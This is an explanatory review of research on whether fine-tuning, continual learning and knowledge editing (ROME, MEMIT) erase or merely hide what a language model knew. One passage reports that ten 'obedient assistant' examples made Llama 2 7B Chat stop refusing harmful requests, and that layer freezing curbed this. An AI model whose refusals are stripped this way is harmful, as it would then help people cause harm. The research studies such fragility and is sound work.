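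A positive result would show that the model has both rules and that the push rule was blocking the principle. Showing that the push rule is older would also require copies of the model saved during training, such as Pythia's, because pretraining mixes physics textbooks with everyday talk from the first step. If the push rule is older, it should already determine the answers in early copies, before any copy can solve new problems with Newton's principle.

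## When fine-tuning removes a rule from a model's output, does the model still know the rule?

Luo and colleagues found that their networks could still interpret certain grammar rules long after they had stopped producing them. Saved copies of a model are most useful when researchers know exactly which rules it learned, so they used an artificial language whose rules they wrote themselves. They trained networks on this language, then removed half the rules from the training data and saved copies as the networks adapted.

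### A language with half its rules deleted

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, a recipe for generating random grammars. Each sentence grows from a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and so on down to the tokens that the network reads. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, or synonyms. In this small example each symbol has two:

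| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q R | S T |
| Q | a b | c d |
| R | e f | g h |

Under the full grammar, P can become Q R and then "a b e f", "c d e f", "a b g h" or "c d g h". (It can also become S T, which has expansions of its own.) Without the deleted rules, only "a b e f" is left.

The grammar in the main experiment had four levels of rules, which produced sentences of 16 tokens. Each level had 24 symbols, and each symbol could be replaced by any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, called synonyms. No pair belonged to two symbols, so every sentence had only one possible tree. The grammar allowed about 11 trillion sentences, and Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer on 128 million of them by next-token prediction. They then deleted three of the six synonyms for every symbol and continued training on sentences from the reduced grammar, for up to ten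 times as many steps as the pretraining. The loss had no special penalty for using the deleted synonyms.

They tracked three things during this fine-tuning. They had the network generate thousands of sentences and parsed each one to measure how often it still used deleted rules. They also took a sentence built from kept rules, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym (in the example, "a b" with "c d"), and measured how similar the network's internal activity was for the two versions. Finally, they tested whether the network could use deleted rules to interpret its input. In the example, a network that recognizes "c d" as Q can infer that R comes next and predict "e". They measured this by the loss on the last token of sentences whose earlier part used deleted rules.

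This last test, unlike a probe for the push rule, can't succeed by detecting information that the new rules also need. The grammar assigns pairs to symbols at random, so the network can't infer from the kept rules that "c d" stands for Q. If it reads "c d" correctly during fine-tuning, it must have retained that meaning from pretraining.

### Reading without writing

At the start of fine-tuning, half of the expansions the network produced were deleted ones. The share fell quickly to nearly zero, first at the lowest level and last at the top. Meanwhile, the network still represented deleted and kept synonyms almost identically, and its predictions after deleted rules stayed close to the best possible from the same context. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time.

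A linear probe gave the same result. Luo and colleagues trained it to identify the symbol behind a group of tokens, using only sentences with kept rules, and then tested it on sentences with deleted rules. The probe can succeed on those only if the network represents "c d" in the same way as "a b", and it succeeded until the late decline.

This is good evidence that the network initially retained the information, which fits suppression. With enough further training, however, the same network also lost the information, so suppression and overwriting can be successive stages of one process. Which one an experimenter reports therefore depends on how far into training they examine the network.

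### Why one takes so much longer

The time t that the network needs to stop producing a rule depends on the rule's level ℓ and on the number of synonyms that remain, m_keep:

t ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2).

With three synonyms left, the top level (ℓ = 4) should take about 5.2 times (9 / 1.73) as long as the bottom level (ℓ = 1). When Luo and colleagues rescaled the training steps by this formula, the curves for the four levels coincided.

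The proposed explanation is that the network takes longer to respond when a higher rule is deleted because the new data push less strongly against its old predictions. At the bottom level, a token has about six possible partners before the deletion, each with a probability of 1/6. Afterwards, three of them have a probability of 1/3 and the others have none, which is a large change. A higher rule affects the tokens through several further choices. There are about 3^ℓ routes from the symbol to the next token, and averaging over N random routes shrinks the differences by a factor of about √N.

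The formula fits the results better than this argument can justify, because the argument assumes that the network only adjusts a simple readout of fixed features. When Luo and colleagues trained a simplified network that could only do this, it matched the real network at the bottom level but was slower at the higher levels. They leave the reason as an open problem.

The loss of the representations has a different cause. Each training step uses a random batch of sentences, so each step also moves the weights a little in a random direction. The training program (a common one called Adam) takes steps of roughly constant size η, the learning rate. If every step points the same way, the weights travel a distance of about ηt in t steps. Random steps partly cancel, and the weights travel only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

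t = d/η for a steady push, and t = (d/η)² for random drift.

With η = 0.0001 and d = 0.01, for example, a steady push takes 100 steps and random drift takes 10,000.

The formulas also predict that tripling the learning rate, η, makes a steady change three times as fast and a random one nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues trained networks at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The time to suppress the deleted rules scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose their representations scaled as 1/η². These results are consistent with the data steadily pushing the network to stop using a rule while random noise gradually erases its knowledge of the rule.

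A rival explanation is that training keeps penalizing the deleted rules until it destroys the network's representations of them. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token that was less than about a three-thousandth as probable as the leading token. The network's use of the deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but it lost their representations on the same schedule as before. That is hard to explain if the continued penalty was responsible.

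### Slowing the drift

If the weights lose the old knowledge by drifting, holding them in place should protect it. Luo and colleagues added a pull towards the pretrained weights w₀ at every step:

w → w + ηλ(w₀ − w),

where λ sets its strength. The network stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly, but a weak pull delayed the loss of their representations and a strong one prevented it for the whole experiment.

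Weight decay, which removes unneeded memorised answers in grokking, is the same pull, but towards zero instead of w₀. It moves the weights away from their pretrained values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps if η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Where this was shorter than the time random drift took, the network lost the representations sooner. Weight decay had almost no effect on how quickly the network stopped using the rules. Two models could therefore behave identically after fine-tuning while only one still has the old rules, because they were trained with different weight decay, a setting that users of the finished models never see.

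### Can a prompt bring the old rules back?

Rewording a request sometimes recovers abilities that fine-tuning seems to have removed from larger language models. Luo and colleagues cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) as part of the evidence for this, and suggest that such models are in the long interval between an ability's suppression and its loss. Their own results make that plausible, since a model in that interval would still have most of what it needs to use the ability.

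However, they also tried a kind of prompting, and it did not bring back the deleted rules. They gave a fine-tuned network the first eight tokens of a sentence from the original grammar, in which about half the expansions used deleted rules, and had it generate the other eight. Nearly every expansion in its continuation used a kept rule. The network could evidently still parse the beginning, because the continuation usually formed a valid sentence with it. Later in fine-tuning, after the representations had decayed, the continuations often no longer fit the beginning.

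These networks therefore retained the rules without any context gating that this test could detect. The different result in larger models may come from their more varied training, since the artificial grammar isn't divided into different kinds of text. Fine-tuning a larger model only on polite English questions may barely change its behaviour on other kinds of text, so prompts of those kinds would still produce mostly the old behaviour.

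Retraining brought the rules back. Luo and colleagues took copies of one network from different points in fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. Copies taken after the rules were suppressed but before they were lost relearned the deleted rules of the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. At the bottom level, these copies were slower than the random network, even though they still represented the rules. This is because a new network learns the bottom rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore doesn't always mean that the old knowledge is gone.

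Comparing a fine-tuned network with one that has random weights also favours the fine-tuned network, because it has already been trained on half the grammar and has learned how the kept rules fit together. A network trained only on the kept rules would be a fairer control.

### French that a model can read but not write

Luo and colleagues included such a control when they repeated the experiment with real languages. They took web documents in English and French, machine-translated every sentence into the other language, and chose the language of each sentence at random. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on these mixed documents, then fine-tuned it on English alone.

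Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the network had almost stopped writing French, but it could still use French sentences to predict the English sentence that followed. After about 100 steps, this ability began to decline. The network also started to represent French sentences and shuffled versions of them more similarly, which suggests it was losing their meaning. By the end of fine-tuning, a relevant French context helped it barely more than it would help a network that had never seen French.

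When retrained on both languages, a copy of the network from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onwards took nearly as long to learn French as a network that had learned only English, so little of the earlier French was left by then. Results were similar for English and Turkish, whose grammars are much less alike than those of English and French.

Events happen in the same order as in the artificial grammar, but the interval is far shorter, and Luo and colleagues ran the fine-tuning only once for each direction. They also fine-tuned two published coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single style of indentation or text formatting, and found a similar separation only in limited cases. A small network kept a suppressed rule for a long time, but that is not enough reason to assume a large model would.

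### An older account: the wrapper

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning changes a model less than it seems to. They argued that it usually leaves the model's existing abilities intact and adds a thin layer of new computation on top, which they called a wrapper.

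In their main example, a network learned to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In the fine-tuning strings, b always occurred exactly once more than a. The network could therefore get the right answer from its old ability:

number of b = number of a + 1.

The fine-tuned network failed on strings without this pattern, but a linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activity. When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the network counted a's again and got worse at the new task. They had searched for neurons whose removal would help the old task, so some improvement was to be expected, but removing so few neurons can hardly teach a network to count.

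Their evidence from relearning is weaker. A network that had relied on the shortcut relearned to count a only modestly faster than a control that had learned only b, in about 3,000 steps instead of 4,500. They also trained small models to write children's stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one fine-tuning procedure, 12 per cent of a model's stories had a twist, the same as for a control that had never seen twists. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the control. But nearly all the percentages they report are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that they based each one on very few stories. The fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists is firmer evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

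The wrapper account now seems to describe the early part of fine-tuning well. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 or 100 times smaller than in pretraining. If the time it took for drift to erase old abilities in their networks also scaled with the inverse square of the learning rate, even the tenfold reduction would have made those abilities last 100 times as long. However, they found that the larger of the two rates could damage what the probe read.

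A wrapper is also very different from a separate store. In the counting network, the new answer depends on the old ability, so removing the count of a would also ruin the answer for b. The grammar networks are no closer to having separate stores, because they represent "c d" and "a b" in nearly the same way, as two forms of one symbol. The old and new behaviour share the knowledge that survived fine-tuning.

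### Deleting a rule and contradicting it

Under the reduced grammar, "c d" no longer appears in the new data as a way to write Q, but the network isn't trained to treat it as wrong. To imitate the conflict between the push rule and Newton's principle, the new data would have to use "c d" for some other symbol, such as T.

Luo and colleagues tried something like this in a smaller experiment. They replaced all the rules at one of the four levels with random new ones, so that most pairs belonged to a new symbol, and trained the network on the result. At first it predicted about as well as a network that knew only the levels below the change. It then slowly relearned the changed level and every level above it. Changing the lowest level disrupted the network most, because all the other levels depend on it.

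A contradiction evidently disrupts a network much more than a deletion does, but this experiment doesn't show what happened to the old rules. It measured how well the network represented the new grammar, and a network could score badly whether it had erased the old meanings or was still applying them. A relearning test that included a control trained only on the new rules could settle this.

### Has anyone tried this with reinforcement learning?

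These findings all concern supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given text. Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Luo and colleagues leave this method to future work, and none of the reinforcement learning studies described here deletes rules from a known grammar and then tracks both the model's output and its representations.

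*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Its networks first learned to predict sequences that depended on two hidden variables. Further training then rewarded answers that were right about one variable, regardless of the other. Several tokens were equally good answers under this reward, and before this training the networks had used the second variable to choose among them.

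After supervised fine-tuning, a linear probe could still recover the ignored information at 98 per cent of the earlier level, counting only the part that also helps to predict the next token. But the ignored variable's influence on the network's answers had fallen to 15 per cent, while it still influenced ordinary next-token prediction. This is a simple form of context gating, in which the same representation feeds both tasks but strongly affects only one.

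With reinforcement learning, the result depended on whether the experimenters added an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The best possible anchored model gives each answer a probability

p_new ∝ p_old · exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the anchor. If two answers earn the same reward and the original model preferred one by three to one, the new model keeps that preference. Trained networks did this too, and with a strong anchor the ignored variable kept its full influence. Without an anchor, the small networks settled on one favourite token for each class of equally good answers, although much of the ignored information was still there. Two language models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, instead exaggerated their old preferences ten to twenty times.

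Li and colleagues erased information only with strong weight decay over 50,000 steps, and only when the network needed it for neither the reward nor next-token prediction. This agrees well with the grammar experiments, where weight decay sped up forgetting and pulling the weights towards their old values prevented it. But their reward did not depend on the second variable and never punished the network for using it, so they did not test a suppressed rule, let alone a contradicted one.

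Other comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At equal performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning lost much less on unrelated tests than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's answer probabilities on the new task had shifted from their original values. In a small image-recognition network, supervised fine-tuning with labels chosen to minimize this shift preserved even more of the old abilities than reinforcement learning did. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the method. However, all these losses are drops in test scores, and the grammar networks show that output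 can be a very poor measure of what a network has retained.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the circuit of attention heads that a model of the same size used to answer chemistry questions. About 68 per cent of the original heads were still in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is odd because the reinforcement learning started from the model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so some heads must have returned to the circuit during the later training. The model was also being trained on chemistry, so the circuit's survival is weak evidence about what happens to older knowledge that new training would suppress.

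Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also used a fully known grammar, but to test whether reinforcement learning creates new strategies. They trained a network to shorten strings one rule at a time, for example "bae" to "bc" and then "bc" to "a". When they rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol, it began to combine steps and go straight from "bae" to "a". After about 12,500 rounds of training, combined steps outnumbered single ones. Both methods give the same answer here, so training did not push the network to suppress the single steps, only to use them less.

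## Why can old facts vanish during training on new facts and then return?

When a network learns something new, it often gets much worse at what it learned before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, a name that suggests the new training has destroyed the old knowledge.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, doubted that such forgetting erases the old knowledge, because language models can forget implausibly fast. They took Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test, and trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. It then refused none of the requests. They next trained it on ten examples of refusals, which could hardly have retaught it what counts as harmful, and its refusal rate returned to about 99 per cent.

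Researchers invented people so that they would know exactly what a model had learned. One of them, Curtis Chase Emley, was born in Elk Grove, California, and works for HP. A network was trained on biographies of 100,000 such people and learned to answer questions about people in them. It was then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10.

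Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout this training, trained each copy for one round on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so training on one couldn't supply the answers to the other. Copies from the first 150 steps still scored nearly 100 per cent, and the copy from the very end scored 96 per cent. The network therefore still contained almost all the old facts, although it had stopped using them in its answers.

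They call this *spurious forgetting* because, in their view, the network keeps the knowledge but loses its *task alignment*, the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. *InstructReplay* (2026) similarly argues that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds rather than a loss of capability. Changes in the weights partly support this view. The first 150 steps changed them in nearly the same directions as learning to answer the old questions had, as if undoing that learning, while later steps changed the lower layers in very different directions. But calling this a loss of task alignment does little to explain it. The old and new questions had the same format, so it isn't obvious why training on the new ones should impair answers to the old ones.

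If the drop in accuracy starts in the lower layers, one remedy is to *freeze* them, which means keeping their weights fixed during training. Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom seven layers and stopped training once the network got over 99 per cent of the new questions right. Its accuracy on the old questions was then 44 per cent instead of 11. The best of four other methods that stored no old data reached 23 per cent, with similar success on the new questions. Mixing a fifth of the old data into the training gave 77 per cent, so freezing prevented only part of the drop.

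Freezing layers also makes it harder for a model to learn. With six layers frozen, Llama complied with about 1 per cent of harmful requests after training on the ten obedience examples, compared with nearly 100 per cent without freezing. In another test, where a model had to learn a long series of changed facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised its success from 62 to 71 per cent, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51 per cent.

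### Old facts that return without practice

The old answers came back in these experiments because the model practised similar ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where further training on the new facts alone brings the old ones back. (There is a precedent in much smaller networks, which Harvey and Stone described in 1996 under the title *Unicycling Helps Your French*.)

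Palit and colleagues also invented people but controlled which answers each group had. For every attribute, such as hometown or employer, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves.

| Set | People | Their answers come from | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | The first half | Pretraining |
| B | 2,000 | The second half | Pretraining |
| C | 500 new people | Both halves | Fine-tuning, first run |
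| B′ | 500 new people | The second half | Fine-tuning, second run |

The experimenters trained a transformer on A and B together until it recalled every fact. When they fine-tuned it on C, its recall of both old sets declined slowly and steadily. When they fine-tuned it on B′ instead, recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A went through a sudden *collapse*, a *recovery* and then a slow *erosion*. In a standard transformer, recall of A fell to 53 per cent by step 30, climbed back to 93 per cent and later declined to 75 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the people in A, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

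In a simpler transformer with attention but no layers of neurons, recall of A fell to 12 per cent, but for 86 per cent of the facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's own half. If someone's hometown was Boston, the network would probably name a city from the other half but still rank Boston above the other possible hometowns in A.

### One push for every old fact

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network, an *associative memory*. It takes a key, which stands for a person and the attribute in question, and returns a value, which is the answer. (Some methods for editing facts treat the layers of a language model in the same way.) Each key is a list of numbers with two parts:

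k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e.

The part μ is the same for every fact, much as all questions about hometowns look alike. The part e is random and differs for each fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. A set of weights W turns the key into a representation, h = Wk. Normalisation then rescales h to a fixed length, and a readout turns the result into scores for the possible answers.

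When training corrects a new fact b, it changes W, and this moves the representation of every old fact a as well. The more similar the two keys, the larger the movement. With k_b · k_a for the similarity of the keys, and δ_b for the error on the new fact,

movement of h_a = −average over b of (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

Random lists of many numbers hardly overlap, so the individual parts contribute almost nothing to the similarity, and k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair. This leaves

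movement of h_a ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts).

The right-hand side does not depend on which old fact a is, so training moves all the old representations in the same direction by about the same distance.

Whether this does harm depends on the new answers. Before fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about unknown people over both halves. The answers in B′ all lie in the second half, so the corrections all push the guesses towards that half. The answers in C lie in both halves, so the pushes towards either half largely cancel.

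Suppose Ann and Ben belong to A, Ann comes from Boston, Ben comes from Denver, and Miami stands for the answers in the second half. To keep the example small, let the three numbers in each representation serve directly as the scores, without normalisation.

| | Boston | Denver | Miami | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, before | 3 | 1 | 0 | Boston |
| Ben, before | 1 | 3 | 0 | Denver |
| Ann, after | 3 | 1 | 5 | Miami |
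| Ben, after | 1 | 3 | 5 | Miami |

Training has added the same vector, (0, 0, 5), to both representations. Recall has fallen from 100 per cent to zero, although Boston still scores 2 points higher than Denver for Ann, and Denver still scores 2 points higher than Boston for Ben. Subtracting that vector, which contains no information about either person, restores both answers.

The collapse leaves the facts in B largely intact because the push raises the half that contains their answers. Those answers rise by roughly similar amounts, so the right one usually still ranks highest.

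### Why more training withdraws the push

Normalisation keeps every representation at the same length, so as the common shift grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks. In the example, Ann's representation grew from a length of 3.2 to 5.9. Rescaling it to 3.2 gives about (1.6, 0.5, 2.7) and reduces Boston's lead over Denver from 2 to 1.1.

The same happens to the new facts, and at first this reduces the loss. The network has not learned these facts yet, so their individual parts favour wrong answers, and the shift makes those parts smaller. Training therefore enlarges the shift further. Once the network learns which answer belongs to which new person, the individual parts become useful, but the shift still keeps them small, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking the shift. The old representations contain the same shift, so they move back too.

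Palit and colleagues derived a formula for this. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual parts. Let m_shared measure how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current guesses, and let m_ind measure the same for the individual parts. The shift grows when

σ · m_shared − s · m_ind

is positive, and shrinks when it is negative.

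With σ = 1, s = 2 and m_shared = 0.1, the expression equals 1.1 while the individual parts are misleading (m_ind = −0.5), so the shift grows. m_shared is small because the shared direction can move a guess into the right half but can't pick an answer within it. When m_ind rises to +0.5, the expression equals −0.9 and the shift shrinks towards 0.2, where the two terms balance. Without normalisation, the term containing m_ind disappears, so nothing reduces the shift. In simulations without normalisation, A collapsed and never recovered.

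The collapse comes first because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each fact. With n new facts, the error on one fact reaches that fact's representation with a weight of 1/n, while the error they all share reaches every representation with a weight of α. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the shared error had 64 times the weight.

If this explanation is right, the collapse should end when the network has learned enough about the new people, however many steps that takes. In the simpler transformer, Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and the low point moved from step 34 to step 100. But at each low point the network knew between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts. (The percentage does depend on how many new facts there are: with 125 new people instead of 500, it was 89.)

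### What wears away for good

The approximation above leaves out the small, random similarities between the individual parts of the keys. Because of these similarities, training on each new fact also pushes every old fact slightly, towards the new fact's answer if their keys happen to be alike. These pushes differ from one old fact to the next, and no later stage of training reverses them, so they accumulate and cause the erosion. When the small network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. The grammar networks also had a fast process and a slow one, though Luo and colleagues traced the slow one to random noise in training.

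Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that similar keys cause forgetting, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a pretrained language model that invented places lie in real countries, for example that Bergadena (a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena) is in Greece. In other runs, the places had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned the new facts perfectly either way. After it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points, so the larger drop was not simply due to a lack of capacity.

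Intermediate kinds of names caused intermediate losses. With 10,000 new facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, rising with the similarity between the model's representations of the invented places and of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with an associative memory they built, in which a shared push fades as the model learns the new facts, while small random pushes add up. They acknowledge that some of the old facts may have become harder to recall without being erased. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that overlap plays a role than that the damage is permanent.

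They also tested ways to prevent this forgetting. When they trained only the attention weights on a mixture of known and unknown facts, the model kept 93 per cent accuracy on other facts it already knew, compared with 78 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but it learned only 1 per cent of the unknown ones. With *self-distillation*, which penalises changes in the model's answer probabilities, the model learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak instead of 15.

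Pulling the weights back towards earlier values helped little unless the pull was strong enough to hinder learning. The same kind of pull had protected the deleted grammar rules, probably because those networks didn't have to learn anything new that required changing the weights.

Mixing a few old facts into the training mainly counteracts the shift. When Palit and colleagues included 16 of the 128 old facts in the small network's fine-tuning, its lowest recall of the others was 50 per cent instead of 17, but its final recall improved less, from 54 to 62 per cent. They suggest that such a shift may be one form of the lost task alignment in Zheng's experiments. It can't be quite the same shift, because the answers about new people in those experiments came from the same lists as the answers about old ones. Something else that the new questions had in common must have caused that collapse.

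### Taking the shift out again

If this explanation is right, removing the common shift should bring the old facts back. To test this in the transformers, Palit and colleagues took all the facts in A about one attribute, averaged the change in their scores since the start of fine-tuning, and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. In the standard transformer, recall at the lowest point rose from 53 to 99 per cent, and only the slow erosion remained. An average over 2,000 people contains no information about which of them comes from Boston, so the network must have kept it.

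They also did the reverse, keeping the average change and discarding the rest. This produced a collapse and a recovery in the simpler transformer, but the collapse was shallower than the real one. The average change brings many old facts close to failing, and the small individual changes then make them fail.

A pretrained language model is a harder test, because nobody designed its keys. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 real-world facts in OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, as they fine-tuned it on new facts in two separate runs. One run used 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other used real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. In both runs, the new answers began with different tokens from the old ones.

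The old facts appeared in many different prompts, so Palit and colleagues had no single average to subtract and changed the weights instead. The change that fine-tuning makes to a block of weights can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the input by adding one pattern to the output. The researchers removed only the largest part of that change from each of the model's 112 blocks. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 per cent of the old facts.

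| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, largest part removed | New facts recalled | New facts, largest part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random part of the same size made no difference to recall of the old facts. But removing the largest part also made the model lose many of the new facts, so it might just have returned the model to an earlier point in training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the altered model with the ordinary model at the point where it first reached the same score on the new facts. For products, when both scored 34 per cent on the new facts, the altered model scored 88 per cent on the old ones and the ordinary model 73 per cent. When both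 scored 66 per cent on the new facts, the figures were 79 and 72 per cent. The removal therefore did more than reverse some of the training, although its advantage was smaller at the higher score.

### When the old facts stay hidden

Recall of the old facts recovered during training on the invented people but not during training on the products, where it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the answer can be guessed from the new subject. The model can't guess an employer from an invented name, so it has to learn each person separately. But a car model is a clue to its carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, and training doesn't undo the shift.

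In the formula, m_shared then stays large. With m_shared = 1, m_ind = 0.5, σ = 1 and s = 2, the two terms cancel and the shift does not change. But the removal raised recall from 55 to 79 per cent, which shows that the old facts had mostly survived. This explanation for the failed recovery is plausible but tentative, because people and products differ in other ways and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

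These are also isolated facts, and the new ones don't contradict the old. For example, a stranger coming from Miami doesn't conflict with Ann coming from Boston. But the push rule and Newton's principle give conflicting predictions for the same puck, and no experiment here included a conflict of that kind. If a principle did hide an intuition through a common shift, further training on the principle would probably not bring the intuition back. A principle helps with many cases, as the kind of product does here, so training would keep the shift.

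### Hidden without a compartment

There is very good evidence that the model retains these facts. Old and new facts use the same weights, and the old ones become unreadable because their representations have all moved together in a space they share with the new ones. This explanation doesn't require a separate store for the old facts or a gate that closes it.

The weight changes support the same conclusion. In the standard transformer, the weights that control where attention is directed accounted for only 3 per cent of the shift at the lowest point. Nearly all of it came from the weights that determine what attention and the neurons add to the representation. If the network had lost A because its attention was no longer directed to the right place, the share from the first group of weights should have been much larger.

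Recall scores alone could easily mislead someone into thinking that A and B have separate stores and that training on B′ damaged one of them, since this training makes A collapse and leaves B nearly intact. Because the split between the halves was random, training on new people with answers from the first half should do the opposite, hiding B and sparing A. Together, the two runs would look like a double dissociation, even though the network learned both sets of facts at the same time and they differ only in their answers.

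## Does editing a fact overwrite the old one?

Knowledge editing deliberately creates the conflict that those experiments lacked. Someone picks a fact the model has already learned and changes the weights until the model gives a different answer. For example, a model that used to complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium" might then complete it with "krypton".

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) followed with MEMIT, which changes many facts together. Researchers usually count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer, or at least assigns it a higher probability than the old one. Tests of output like these can't show whether the model has lost the old answer or has only stopped producing it.

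### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Both methods treat a block of weights W inside a layer as an associative memory, like the one that Palit and colleagues built. Following the account in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), ROME would edit the fact about Marie Curie in three steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the list of numbers that enters W at the last token of her name. This list is the key, k.
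2. Leave the weights alone and use gradient steps to find a value, v*, that would make the model answer "krypton" if W produced it in place of its usual output.
3. Add a small matrix Δ to the weights, giving W′ = W + Δ, so that the new weights turn k into v*.

In its simplest form, the added matrix is

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k).

The first bracket is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The rest of the formula makes Δ respond to an input in proportion to its similarity to Curie's key. A matrix made from two lists of numbers in this way has *rank one*, which is where ROME gets its name. The edit leaves a recognisable trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to work out which layer someone has edited.

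Suppose Curie's key is (1, 0) and the layer turns it into (2, 0), where the first number is support for "radium" and the second is support for "krypton". If v* is (0, 6), then Δ adds (−2, 6) whenever this key appears, which removes the layer's support for radium and adds strong support for krypton. Another scientist's key might be (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles Curie's, so Δ adds (−1.2, 3.6) there too, even though the edit was meant only for Curie. ROME's full formula accounts for the keys that other texts produce, to keep such side effects small.

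MEMIT fits many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new weights to produce the chosen value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the whole batch. MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

ROME overwrites the old fact in the layer it edits. Once W′ maps Curie's key to (0, 6), nothing remains there of the old value, (2, 0). But other layers may also carry the fact about radium, and ROME doesn't change them.

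### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old facts by removing weights from edited models. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to facts of ten types, and each edit produced its own version of the edited layer. They trained a single *mask* for all these versions. A mask is a grid with a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to remove.

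Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to make the original answer at least 20 times as probable as the edited one. The training also penalised masks that removed more than a tenth of the layer's weights or moved the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model. They then applied the finished mask to 1,700 edits of other facts of the same ten types. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 facts.

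| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer preferred, training edits | Original answer preferred, unseen edits | Same top answer as the unedited model, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
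| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in about 7 per cent of cases at most, and usually in fewer than 2 per cent.

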